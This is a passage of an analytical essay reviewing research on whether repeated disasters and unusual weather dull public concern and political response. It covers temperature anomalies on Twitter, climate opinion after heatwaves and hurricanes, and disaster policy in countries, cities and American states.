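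Meng and colleagues interviewed very few people, and each only once, so their account of how fear changed relies on participants' memory. Their participants were also responding to a constant hidden threat, whereas the public responds to a series of visible disasters. Still, the distinction between adaptive and erosive calm applies quite well to disasters. When a town reacts calmly to its fifth flood, one can check whether it has better drains, earlier warnings and a practiced evacuation plan. The calm is adaptive if the town has made these improvements, but erosive if it comes only from the water having stopped at the doorstep four times. Erosive calm is closely related to the complacency that follows a near miss.

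Suppose politicians in two towns pass equally few flood laws, in one town because they have already acted and in the other because they see no need to. If residents of both towns also give the same answers in surveys of fear, neither the surveys nor the number of new laws would reveal the difference between the towns.

### Full alarm and no law

The explanations so far all assume that the people who respond have changed, but it is also possible that nobody has grown used to disasters. Each one may cause as much horror as the last, and a majority may want the same reform every time, while a well-organized group that would lose from the reform blocks it every time. The powerful few in Downs's account do not lose interest in defending what they have.

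Opposition to new laws can also weaken the political response over time. The first disaster may catch opponents unprepared. By the fifth, they have an organization, donors, arguments and allies on the relevant committees, so the same amount of public anger achieves less. A researcher who counted only laws would see fewer passed after each successive disaster and might call this habituation.

Blocked reform has a recognizable pattern on the ladder of responses described in the previous section. News coverage and public concern hold up after each disaster, and legislators keep introducing bills, but the bills die. Where opponents are weak, similar disasters should still produce laws. If people had stopped caring, coverage, concern and the number of bills introduced should fall too, whether or not opponents were strong. American mass shootings provide the richest evidence for this comparison.

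Repeated defeat may eventually discourage the public from acting too. People who wrote to their representatives after four disasters without result may not write after the fifth. They would look fatigued in a count of letters or marches, but would still say they wanted the law if asked. They would also act quickly if the law had a chance of passing. If its opponents lost an election, the old bill could pass within weeks, without a new disaster.

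## Unusual temperatures and public opinion on climate

Weather is a good first test of these explanations because it repeats so often. Thermometers record temperatures in every American county every week, regardless of public interest, so researchers can compare places that have had several unusual years in a row with places that have had only one. Gradual warming is too slow to count as a focusing event, which makes it a useful contrast with sudden disasters.

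### How long unusual weather stays worth mentioning

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter to measure how quickly people get used to unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion geolocated posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those containing words about the weather. They defined a week's temperature anomaly in each county as the difference between that week's temperature and the county's 1981–1990 average for the same week of the year.

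People posted more about a given temperature when it was unusual for the place and season than when it was typical. They posted most about unusual cold in already cold weather and unusual heat in already hot weather. These comparisons control for rain, cloud, humidity, the season and the number of Twitter users in the county.

To find out whether repetition mattered, Moore and colleagues related each week's posts to that year's anomaly and also to the anomalies of the previous 15 years. Statisticians call this a distributed lag model. In simplified form,

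log(posts) = β₀a₀ + β₁a₁ + … + β₁₅a₁₅ + controls,

where a₀ is this year's anomaly, a₁ is last year's, and so on. If people ignored past weather, only β₀ would matter. If they get used to unusual temperatures, some of the later coefficients will have the opposite sign and cancel it out. Adding up the coefficients from β₀ to βₙ gives the effect of an anomaly that has already lasted n years.

In the coldest quarter of the sample, weather 2 to 8 years earlier, and especially 2 to 4 years earlier, cancelled the rise in posts about the cold. Once a county had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, its residents no longer posted more about the cold. People stopped commenting on unusual heat even sooner.

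Although the paper is about global warming, its result for heat is less certain than its result for cold. Moore and colleagues limited the hot sample to weeks with relative humidity above 80 percent, because humid heat is harder on the body. When they dropped that limit, the initial effect of heat shrank and the margins of error became large. Editors may also have contributed to the decline in posts about unusual temperatures, if they lost interest in the subject and their readers followed. News organizations wrote less than 5 percent of the posts, but they could still have influenced the rest.

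People might stop remarking on a temperature for two reasons. They may have adapted, by buying warmer coats or air conditioners, so that the weather bothers them less. Or they may have normalized it, so that it no longer surprises them but is just as unpleasant. Counting posts about the weather cannot distinguish adaptation from normalization, because both would reduce the number of posts.

Moore and colleagues therefore scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, by subtracting negative sentiment from positive. Extreme cold and humid heat both made these posts more negative. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered at about the time they stopped talking about the weather. Instead, it stayed just as low, even after five to ten years of continuous exposure. People had come to treat these conditions as normal and stopped remarking on them, but had not adapted to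 them.

Mood on Twitter is a crude measure of harm. An air conditioner can save an old person's life without making anyone's posts more cheerful, so the measure could have missed some adaptation. Still, the result is evidence against the view that people stopped commenting on unusual temperatures because these were no longer a problem.

It also looks more like learning than simple habituation. People's expectation of the weather changed, whereas under simple habituation the unpleasantness itself should have worn off. The imaginary person with the Gamma distribution in the previous section gave every past year equal weight, but these Americans seem to have judged the weather almost entirely by the last eight years. After eight ordinary years, they should find the old extremes remarkable again.

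### Why steady warming never feels large

These estimates can be turned into a formula for what people regard as normal. The baseline in year y is a weighted average of the temperatures in the same week 2 to 8 years earlier:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8),

where each weight is in proportion to the estimated coefficient for that year, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a place warms by 0.04°C a year, and people compare its current weather with weather that is on average five years old. The current temperature will be 5 × 0.04 = 0.2°C above that baseline, whether the warming has lasted 10 years or 50.

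| Years of warming | Anomaly against the starting temperature | Anomaly against a baseline five years old |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4°C | 0.2°C |
| 25 | 1.0°C | 0.2°C |
| 50 | 2.0°C | 0.2°C |

The perceived anomaly equals the speed of warming multiplied by the age of the baseline, and doesn't depend on the total warming so far. If the place began to warm twice as fast, the perceived anomaly would eventually double to 0.4°C. If warming stopped after 50 years, the perceived anomaly would vanish within eight more years, although the place would still be 2°C hotter than when the warming began.

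An anomaly of 0.2°C is easy to miss because temperatures vary from year to year. If random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3°C around that average, about one year in four will be cooler than people expect. Moore and colleagues got a similar figure when they applied their shifting baseline to 40 climate simulations of a future with very high emissions. On average, 26 percent of years in this century were cooler than the baseline, even as temperatures rose far above those of 1981–2010.

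The same arithmetic applies to anything that gets worse by a constant amount each year. A shifting baseline does much less to conceal compound growth. If some harm grows by 10 percent a year, each year's total is about 61 percent higher than the total five years before, no matter how long the growth has been going on.

It is less certain whether any of this affects politics. In a preliminary test, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change across American counties was related to temperature anomalies measured against the shifting baseline, even after they controlled for warming since the 1980s. They call for further work, and a single comparison between counties can't settle the question.

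### Frozen lakes and other yes-or-no events

Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures, and they suggest that storms, droughts, fires and floods may be harder to normalize. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to that idea with an experiment on graphs. The researchers told participants about a fictional town where people used to skate on the lake in winter. Some participants saw a graph of the town's winter temperatures since 1939. Others saw a graph that marked only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The trends in the two sets of data were equally strong.

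Participants who saw the lake graph rated climate change's impact on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Across the experiments, which had 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that means about two thirds of the people who saw the lake graph gave a higher rating than the average person who saw the temperature graph. The result was similar with records from real lakes.

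In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues asked about 400 people whether the data showed a sudden change. Of those shown the lake data, 73 percent thought so, compared with 56 percent of those shown temperatures. The lake had gradually been freezing less often, but a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones creates what Liu and colleagues call an illusion of sudden change.

Disasters are also yes-or-no events, since a river either floods the town or doesn't. By this reasoning, a rising number of floods should be easier to notice than a rising average temperature. The comparison may not extend far, though, because the participants saw eighty years of winters at a glance, while someone living through those winters has to remember them. After fifteen winters in a row without a freeze, an unfrozen lake also becomes normal. The experiment did not measure support for any policy either.

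Record temperatures also turn a gradual trend into separate events. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* compared 1,605 survey respondents' views of the weather in 2022 with the number of record hot days where they lived. Respondents who had more of these days were more likely to say daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years. But they were no more likely to believe in climate change, so noticing a change in the weather is apparently not enough to change someone's mind about the cause.

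### A few weeks of concern

Researchers have studied the effect of weather on climate opinion for two decades, but a review of 73 papers concluded that the relationship "still remains unclear" (cited in Visconti and Young 2024, *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*). Of the 32 papers in that review that asked people about their own experience of unusual weather, 27 found a link with their opinions. But people who already worry about the climate are more likely to think they have experienced the effects of climate change. Papers that used weather measurements instead had much more mixed results.

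A better method is to question the same people repeatedly and get the weather from instruments. Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, did this with a large British survey conducted all year round. Interviewers don't plan their visits around the weather, so it is largely chance whether someone answers just after a burst of extreme heat. Sansone compared the answers people gave in the 30 days after such heat with those they gave at other times.

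Extreme heat raised an index of climate beliefs by about 3 percent of its average, and the effect faded within two to three months. Spells of three days or more had a larger effect than shorter ones, and moderately unusual warmth had none. Most of the people who changed their answers had been less concerned to begin with, such as readers and viewers of right-leaning news. Their everyday behavior did not become significantly greener.

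If concern fades in three months and heatwaves come a year apart, almost none of it is left when the next one arrives. In the first section's formula for accumulated concern, f would be close to 1. Repeated heatwaves should then have no lasting effect on concern in either direction.

Sansone's long-run result comes from 12,833 people who answered the same questions twice, about six years apart, between 2012 and 2020. Their climate beliefs became stronger by roughly 5 points on a 100-point scale. But people who had been through the most spells of unusual warmth gained about 2 points less than comparable people who had been through none. Habituation alone can't explain this gap, because it can reduce the response to another warm spell to zero but can't make it negative.

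Sansone suggests motivated reasoning, meaning that people for whom climate change is most frightening or expensive explain away the evidence to protect themselves. Consistent with this, the estimated effect was about twice as large among the people who had been most concerned at the start, and larger among homeowners than others, though neither difference was statistically reliable. The belief that weakened most was that the environmental crisis had not been exaggerated, which suggests another explanation. People who had heard dire warnings and then lived through eight warm spells unharmed may have felt reassured, as people often do after a near miss.

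Pleasant weather could also play a part. Sansone argues against this because the effect came entirely from September to May, when warmth should be less enjoyable. But a warm week in February may well be more welcome than a hot one in July, and people are unlikely to see it as a catastrophe.

The long-run result is also tentative because it depends on adjustments to the data. Before adjustment, people gained between 5.1 and 5.5 points whether they had been through many warm spells or none. The difference of 2 points appears only after Sansone allows for where people lived and how their circumstances had changed. Those adjustments are reasonable, and the result holds under several variations of them. But Britain held a referendum on leaving the European Union in the middle of the period, and Sansone acknowledges that such political changes could have affected some areas more than others.

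Sansone also found no clear effect of extreme temperatures on happiness, sleep or optimism. This fits poorly with the gloomy posts in the American data, but the two measures are very different, and British heat is seldom as humid as the heat Moore and colleagues studied.

### Disasters that people don't connect with the climate

Disasters might make a stronger impression than a warm week. Visconti and Young tested whether four kinds of disaster affected opinion, using an American survey that questioned the same people in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Respondents chose among five statements, from denying climate change to calling for immediate action. Visconti and Young compared respondents whose county had its first federally declared disaster in the year before a survey to respondents whose county had none.

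Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect. A first fire moved opinion by 0.08 points on the five-point scale, and the effect was gone a year later. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.155. Even if none of the four kinds of disaster had any effect, four independent tests would have about a 19 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. However, a federal declaration covers a whole county, including many people whose homes were never in danger, so the effect on people whose homes were threatened may be larger than the average.

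A survey taken several months after a disaster could also miss a brief response. Researchers were able to look sooner after Hurricane Helene, which struck the southeastern United States in late September 2024 and killed more than 250 people. They had questioned 1,155 Americans a month earlier, and they put the same questions to the same people immediately after the storm. The University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* reports no change in views on climate change, concern about extreme weather, or willingness to vote for politicians who favored stricter climate policy. Responses differed far more between Democrats and Republicans than between the affected regions and the rest of the country.

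Disasters usually gain political force through national news, so a hurricane could alarm people far outside its path. Comparing people in its path with people elsewhere would miss a rise in concern that was equal in both groups. The Helene study's before-and-after design would have detected such a rise, at least a large one, and there was none.

Research on the German floods of 2021 also found little effect on climate opinion. Climate Communication Lab's *Linking climate and extreme weather* describes work by Hoenow and colleagues, who found no change in support for climate policy after the floods, either in the affected districts or elsewhere in the country. Support was already very high, so it may have had little room to rise. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* draws on a survey of more than 600,000 Germans before and after the floods, and on local results from that September's federal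 election. Direct exposure had a negligible effect on concern about the climate and on votes for the Green Party. Gärtner and Schoen (2021) followed up to 18,010 German voters from 2016 to 2019 and found that unusual local weather had no sustained effect on their climate opinions.

These findings are not evidence that people had got used to disasters. Even a first flood or hurricane did little to change climate opinion, so there was little response to decline. The explanation seems to lie earlier, in how people decide what kind of problem a disaster is. After Helene, according to the researchers, news coverage was mostly about how well politicians and institutions had handled the emergency. Someone could be horrified by the storm, follow the news for days and demand better disaster relief without thinking about carbon emissions.

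Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, examined this link in surveys of 71,922 people in 68 countries. They asked respondents how much climate change had increased the impact of extreme weather in their country and how strongly they supported five climate policies. They also estimated the share of each country's population affected by seven kinds of extreme weather in an average year over the past few decades.

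Cologna and colleagues found that people who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies. For five of the seven kinds of weather they studied, the share of a country's population exposed made no difference to that support. Countries with more exposure to wildfires showed more support and those with more exposure to heavy rain showed less, but both associations disappeared in further checks. The study measured exposure by country and could not identify which respondents had lived through a disaster.

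Support for climate policy might rise if weather presenters explained the link between extreme weather and climate change more often. But Cologna and colleagues point out that the causation could run the other way, with support for climate policy leading people to make that link. Someone who already wants a carbon tax has a good reason to attribute floods to climate change.

Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, found a similar pattern in behavior. They gave 1,451 American adults a series of choices between a larger bonus and lower carbon emissions. The emissions were real, and participants had to move a cursor over each figure to see it, which let the researchers measure how long they looked at it. Democrats looked at the emissions for relatively longer than Republicans and had about twice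 the odds of choosing the lower-emission option. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather also paid more attention to emissions. Extreme weather in a participant's county during the previous 30 days made no difference overall.

Exposure did seem to matter for some people. Among participants who saw little connection between extreme weather and climate change, those with recent exposure paid more attention to emissions. In Cologna's surveys, exposure to droughts, floods and fires was associated with greater policy support mainly among people who made little connection between weather and climate, although the pattern was reversed for heatwaves and tropical cyclones. The brief rise in concern that Sansone found also occurred among less concerned people. This is roughly what one would expect if people were learning, because those already convinced have less to learn.

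### Two hundred and eighty definitions of extreme weather

All these findings depend on what counts as extreme weather, which researchers can define in many ways. They can count days above 30°C, or days that are unusually hot for the time of year. They can compare those days with the past 10 or 25 years, and set the cutoff at the hottest 5 or 10 percent. In *How to Prove Anything with the Weather* (2026), Franziska Quoß and Lukas Rudolph count at least 280 plausible measures.

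In *The hidden universe of operationalizing natural experiments* (2025), Quoß and Rudolph tested 34 definitions of extreme weather on the same data, keeping the analysis otherwise unchanged. The data came from a survey of almost 3,000 Swiss residents at the beginning of 2018 and again at the end of 2019, with two record-breaking summers in between. Thirty-one definitions produced no significant effect on support for stricter climate policy. Two suggested that extreme weather had increased support, and one that it had reduced it.

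With the usual 5 percent threshold, 34 tests should produce one or two significant results by chance, so finding three is not surprising. But a researcher who had tried only one definition could have reported a rise, a fall or no change. Published studies mostly report a rise. Quoß and Rudolph suspect this is partly because researchers are less likely to submit disappointing results, and journals are less likely to accept them.

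Sansone's long-run result is vulnerable to this objection. It holds when Sansone counts either warm days or warm spells, but disappears when the measure is total heat. Sansone argues that total heat mostly reflects each area's permanent climate, which the analysis already removes. That is plausible, but the finding still depends on one family of definitions. Moore's result for humid heat has a similar weakness, while the result for cold held under several changes to the model.

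The objection applies much less to the finding that single events have small and short-lived effects on opinion. The Swiss analysis found this across 34 definitions, and the Helene study examined a hurricane, so it didn't depend on a temperature threshold. The objection also doesn't apply to the association between blaming climate change and supporting climate policy, because researchers measured both by asking people.

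Quoß and Rudolph also found that Swiss people with more exposure to extreme weather were no more likely than people with less exposure to think the weather had been extreme. If they didn't notice the extra exposure, it could hardly have changed their politics. But two record summers may have made an impression on everyone, including people in the cooler valleys who saw the heat on television, and a comparison within one country would not detect that. In Britain, climate beliefs rose by about 5 points among people who had been through no warm spells, so something other than local weather was making the whole country more concerned.

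## Hurricanes and floods: public attention and new law

Hurricanes allow a more direct test than warm weeks do. Each one has known dates, a name people search for online, a death toll and a repair bill, so researchers can compare the attention that different storms receive. Governments can also respond with ordinary measures, such as tightening building codes or moving people off a floodplain. Voters can demand these measures without connecting the storm to climate change. That matters because Hurricane Helene did not change opinion on the climate, according to the University of Gothenburg.

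### Searches for eighteen hurricanes

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. It measures public attention using a year of data from Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term. Attention to hurricanes fell significantly during the pandemic and was still lower afterward.

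The study attributes the "numbing" to the pandemic rather than to habituation from repeated storms. On this account, the pandemic brought political polarization and a surge of information, misinformation and disinformation, which left storms less able to focus attention and made it harder for advocates to convey what a storm meant. If that is right, a hurricane in 2023 would have drawn less interest than one in 2017 even if none had struck in between.

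But the later storms also came after more hurricanes, so comparing the three periods can't separate overload from habituation. Comparing storms within each period would help. If repetition dulls interest, the sixth storm before the pandemic should have drawn fewer searches than the first, assuming both were equally severe. If overload is the cause, interest should have dropped abruptly in 2020, and searches about other subjects should have dropped too.

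There is some evidence that other subjects did lose attention during the pandemic. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes research by Mrkva, who found that Google searches for 12 other issues fell as coverage of the coronavirus rose. That could explain weak interest in the six pandemic storms, but not in the six later ones, unless something that reduced interest outlasted the pandemic. Polarization and misinformation may have, but people may also have changed how they look things up. Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches, so the figure for a hurricane falls if people start using Google for more things or start following storms on another app.

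The choice of storms is a bigger worry, because attention varies enormously from one hurricane to the next. The best evidence on how much it varies comes from Twitter.

### How long a storm holds attention

Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues (2021), in *Hurricanes and hashtags*, counted hashtags such as #hurricaneharvey in the English posts from a sample of about a tenth of all Twitter posts from 2009 to 2019. In the years for which they had storm tracks, 75 North Atlantic storms reached hurricane strength. For each storm they measured the hashtag's peak day, its total use over a year, and how many days it took to reach 90 percent of that total.

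Public attention to a hurricane typically took one to four days to fade. Harvey, the most damaging hurricane of the decade, took 15 days, and Maria, which killed more than 3,000 people, took 175. Irene, which destroyed an estimated $14 billion of property in 2011, received 99 percent of its attention within 12 days. Attention to Maria probably lasted more because the continuing crisis in Puerto Rico kept producing news than because people remembered the storm. A legislature that needs several months to draft a bill will usually still be working on it long after public attention has faded.

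Attention also rose steeply with the death toll, especially among the strongest hurricanes. A storm with ten times as many deaths got about four times as much attention in category 1, and more than twenty times as much in category 5, the top of the wind scale. On these estimates, ten category 1 hurricanes that kill ten people each attract more attention in total than one that kills a hundred, but a single category 5 hurricane attracts more than ten less deadly ones with the same combined death toll. The category 5 figure rests on only six storms, however, and its margin of error is wide enough that this reversal may not be real.

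This variation makes six storms per period a small sample. Harvey's hashtag was used more than 11 times as often as Irene's. If one period had five storms like Irene and one like Harvey, and the next had six like Irene, average hashtag use would fall by 64 percent even if people were as responsive as before. If searches vary as much as hashtags do, a study of 18 hurricanes has to match the storms closely for severity and location before it can attribute a decline to any other cause.

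Such differences are easy to mistake for habituation, as the 2017 season shows. Harvey, Irma and Maria struck within about a month of one another. The last column of this table gives each storm's peak attention divided by the number of people it affected.

| Hurricane | People affected | Peak hashtag use per 10,000 words | Peak per million people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 19 million | 3.5 | 0.18 |
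| Irma | 19 million | 4.6 | 0.24 |
| Maria | 4 million | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Maria's peak was only a seventh of Harvey's, but that may not reflect exhaustion after two earlier storms, because Maria affected far fewer people. Per person affected, its peak was about two thirds of Harvey's. Most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish, and the storm knocked out 95 percent of the island's cell towers, so a count of English-language tweets was bound to miss many of the people who cared most. Irma had a higher peak than Harvey, and people were tweeting about it long before it reached land. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the destruction in Texas had primed them to talk about hurricanes, which would be sensitization, at least over a couple of weeks.

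Research on news coverage suggests the same. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes work by Boydstun and colleagues, who compared pairs of similar events in which only one set off a week or more of saturation coverage. They found that similar items in recent news were part of the "fuel" for such coverage. A recent flood can therefore help the next one get into the headlines, because reporters already have a story it fits.

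Even a storm that holds public attention may not interest people in climate change. Scientific American reports on an analysis of 65 million tweets about a different set of 18 hurricanes, in which posts about climate change from affected areas rose by an average of 80 percent in the three weeks after each storm. In Australia, however, storms and floods did not lead people to search for information on climate change for months, as bushfires did between 2008 and 2020, according to The Conversation's *Bushfires focus public attention on climate change for months*.

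### Disaster policy in 85 countries

Attention may matter less than it seems if disasters don't lead to better policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested the "disaster-reform hypothesis", the idea that disasters push governments to reduce the risk of future ones. It measured policy using governments' scores of their own progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a voluntary international agreement of 2005. Participating governments rated 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and public education, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

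For each of 85 countries, the researchers subtracted the average score for 2007–2011 from the average for 2011–2015. They compared this change with the country's disasters in 2007–2011, measured by events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. Each measure was relative to the country's own history, so a frequency of 2 means twice as many events as usual. The data included 10,976 events since 1970, but the older ones served only to establish what was normal for each country.

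Scores rose by about 0.2 points on average, and roughly three quarters of the countries reported some improvement. Neither the frequency nor the severity of disasters made any clear difference. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, whether "normal" meant the previous 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Chile and Japan, for example, both suffered losses several times their usual level. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise in the sample, while Japan's did not change.

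Japan's result also shows that the measure can miss a large reform, because it averages a country's scores on 22 general activities. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdowns at Fukushima, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator the following year.

The scores also came from officials judging their own governments, and a 3 may not mean the same thing in every country. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that officials had little reason to exaggerate, because nobody rewarded or punished countries for their scores. But even honest errors make a real relationship look weaker. If half the variation in the scores were random error, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as about 0.28.

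The sample is also fairly small for detecting modest effects. By the standard formula, a study of 85 countries has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but slightly less than an even chance of detecting one of 0.2. The null result is therefore good evidence against a strong general tendency for disasters to improve national policy, at least as governments score it. The study could still have missed a weak tendency, or a strong effect in a minority of countries.

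Quick reforms may also have gone undetected. Suppose a flood in 2007 prompted reforms that raised a country's score from 2 to 3 in time for the first report. That 3 would be included in the 2007–2011 average, the baseline for measuring later progress. If the score stayed at 3, the country would appear not to have changed.

The result also does not show that governments had become less responsive through long familiarity with disasters, because the comparison tests only whether a few unusually bad years prompt reform. A country that has ten floods every year gets a frequency score of about 1, and so does a country that has one flood every five years and has just had one at the usual interval.

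A simpler reason for the lack of reform may be that most people come through a disaster in their region unharmed. *How Much do People Care about Climate Natural Disasters?* (2026) uses data on more than 2 million people in 93 countries over three decades, and finds that disasters in a typical person's region barely affect their happiness or satisfaction with life. The victims suffer badly, but they are a minority, and the majority mostly shapes what governments do. Happiness is an imperfect guide to politics, though, since people who are content may still vote for flood protection.

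### What 549 cities did

Local officials live closer to the damage, so they might respond where national governments don't. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. They sorted the measures by whether they addressed a kind of disaster that had recently struck the region, another kind, general preparedness, or something else. Nearly half addressed a kind that had recently struck.

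Cities in regions with more disasters did not take more measures against the kinds they had experienced once the researchers accounted for the city's size, the time since the last disaster and the country's political institutions, although they did in the unadjusted data. Large cities in stable countries took more measures of almost every kind, however many disasters they had. Even after the adjustments, cities with more disasters took fewer measures against kinds they had not recently experienced. A city that keeps flooding may concentrate on floods and neglect heatwaves.

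That last finding may be partly arithmetic, though. A region that has suffered floods, storms and wildfires has few kinds of disaster left to experience, so fewer of its cities' measures can fall into that category.

Economic damage prompted more measures against the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with high political stability and merit-based public administration. Deaths and the number of people affected generally made no difference. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that costly disasters may mobilize powerful business interests, while victims' groups have less money and influence. If so, a city's response depends partly on who suffers the loss.

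Deaths matter more in the American evidence. Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* describes a study of 15 extreme weather events between 2012 and 2017. Communities adopted policies aimed at future disasters only after a high-impact event, one with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. The two findings are compatible if deaths are necessary for reform but rarely sufficient. If most deadly disasters lead to no reform, an average over hundreds of cities will show little effect of deaths, even if almost every reform followed a deadly disaster.

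Cities were more likely to act after recent disasters, while older ones had no effect. However, the data do not show when cities first adopted their measures, so some measures may predate the disasters thought to have prompted them.

### Floods that add up

O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, reached a more encouraging result by studying one policy in the United States. Some states have adopted policies to buy flood-prone homes and land to reduce damage from future floods. O'Donovan asked whether adoption depends on a single striking flood or on several in succession, and built indices of the floods each state had experienced in the ten years before it changed its policy.

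O'Donovan argues that a disaster's place in a series matters more than its rarity. After one flood, officials can disagree about whether it was a freak event, whether the levees failed or whether people should be living there. Further floods make it easier to agree on the problem and a fitting solution. An aggregate focusing event is a cluster of disasters that together prompt a policy change when no single one would.

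In its simplest form, an index of this kind adds up the floods in a moving window:

A(t) = E(t−1) + E(t−2) + E(t−3),

where E(t−1) is the number of floods in the year before the decision, and so on. Three floods in three consecutive years give a total of 3. Three floods spread evenly over a decade never give more than 1. The same number of disasters can therefore have a very different political effect depending on their spacing, as in the first section's arithmetic about concern that drains away between disasters.

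O'Donovan found that policy change was triggered partly by the floods that had accumulated over the previous three years. Single floods mattered too, so the study supports both the older idea of a focusing event and the newer idea of accumulation. O'Donovan calls the three-year result exploratory, and it needs to be confirmed on other data. Testing several time windows also makes a chance result more likely, as does testing many definitions of extreme weather.

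Money could also produce the pattern. In 1993, after severe flooding in the Midwest, Congress passed a law that helped states buy flood-prone property. Birkland explains in *Lessons of Disaster* that the law raised the federal money available for prevention from 10 to 15 percent of the relief granted after each disaster. A state with three floods in three years would have received three rounds of funding. It might start buying land because it could finally afford to, even if its officials and voters thought no differently about floods.

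O'Donovan's result is compatible with the study of 85 countries because the two measured different things. O'Donovan examined whether American states adopted a particular remedy after the kind of disaster it addresses. The study of 85 countries combined floods with earthquakes, epidemics and insect infestations, and compared them with a government's average score on 22 activities. If Missouri bought out a flooded neighborhood, the score for the United States would barely change.

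The level of government can't be the whole explanation, since cities are even more local and the frequency of disasters had little effect on them. The kind of policy and the time between disasters seem more important. A buyout is an obvious answer to repeated flooding, the kind of ready-made solution that Kingdon thought a policy window required. General preparedness is less clearly connected to the last disaster, and fewer people demand it. O'Donovan's three-year window and the cities' response to recent events both suggest that disasters have to come fairly close together to reinforce one another. A study of several kinds of flood policy across American states could test whether repeated disasters affect only measures that deal directly with the damage.

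### Earthquake experts and hurricane relief

Whether political pressure lasts from one disaster to the next depends partly on whether anyone keeps applying it. Birkland compared *New York Times* coverage of earthquakes and hurricanes from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of the 376 hurricane stories appeared without a particular storm to report, while 210 of the 345 earthquake stories appeared without a particular earthquake. Many of those 210 stories were about the danger of a future earthquake, a subject so rare in hurricane coverage that Birkland didn't create a category for it. Even when a disaster was in the news, 16 percent of earthquake stories discussed ways to reduce future damage, compared with 4 percent of hurricane stories.

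Congressional hearings showed a similar difference. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on Birkland's earlier book *After Disaster*, witnesses at hearings that followed a specific earthquake talked mostly about relief. When no specific earthquake was under discussion, witnesses talked instead about the federal program for reducing earthquake hazards. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about relief whether or not a specific hurricane was under discussion.

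Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, summarizes Birkland's explanation that earthquake policy has a broader and more cohesive coalition behind it. Between earthquakes, engineers and seismologists still have research to present and a program to defend. Congress created that program in 1977 in response to concerns raised by the 1964 Alaska earthquake and the 1971 earthquake in San Fernando, California. Windstorms had no comparable program until 2004, when Congress modeled one on the earthquake program and attached it to that program's renewal.

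Two hazards are too few to prove that the experts made the difference. Earthquakes strike without warning, so reporters always have a reason to write about the next one, but forecasters can track a hurricane for days, so reporters can wait until one is on its way. The experts' success was also limited, since Birkland found that outside California, states did little planning for earthquakes and local building codes usually ignored them.

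Congress has kept passing laws on hurricanes and floods. Birkland's selected list of federal laws on natural hazards has 15 entries between 1950 and 2004, four of them from the last five years of that period. But most of the early laws paid for relief and repairs, and prevention became prominent only from 1988. Even then, spending under the main federal prevention program from 1988 to mid-1996 was less than 2 percent of what the government spent on general disaster relief.

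Birkland cites an estimate that each dollar spent on prevention brings four dollars in benefits, which suggests that favoring relief over prevention is expensive. But relief has identifiable recipients who are grateful before the next election, while nobody can identify the houses that prevention saved from flooding. The Clinton administration had seen FEMA, the federal emergency agency, mishandle Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and learned that fast relief brings political benefits. Members of Congress have often won colleagues' votes for a relief bill by adding money for earlier disasters in those colleagues' districts.

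Relief can take the place of prevention. Victims who receive quick help have less reason to be angry, and those who want their homes back soon may resent a new building code that delays the work. Making a town safer costs least during rebuilding, but that is also when residents are least interested in the next disaster. Subsidized flood insurance can add to the danger, because premiums that are too low encourage people to build where it floods.

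Reconstruction also uses up public money. In *Defocusing Disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) model how this affects policies to cut greenhouse gas emissions. A disaster in their model makes voters more worried about the climate, but it also destroys output and leaves the government with a repair bill, so greater concern may not lead to stronger policy. The same budget problem could limit flood prevention. However, Nohrstedt and colleagues caution that their study of 85 countries gives no evidence that recovery spending kept policy from improving.

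A government that sends generous relief after every hurricane is responding to each storm, even if it never moves anyone off the coast. Counting only prevention laws would make it look indifferent. To detect habituation, a researcher would also have to find that relief became slower or smaller after later storms that did similar damage.

Experts can lose a program even when it seems to be working. In 1997, FEMA created Project Impact, which encouraged towns and local businesses to prepare for disasters together. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, supporters credited the project with the relatively light damage in Seattle. The Bush administration ended the project that year, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million of its funding. Birkland argues that the project was easy to end partly because it began within FEMA, so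 no law required the agency to continue it, and partly because it had too few local advocates.

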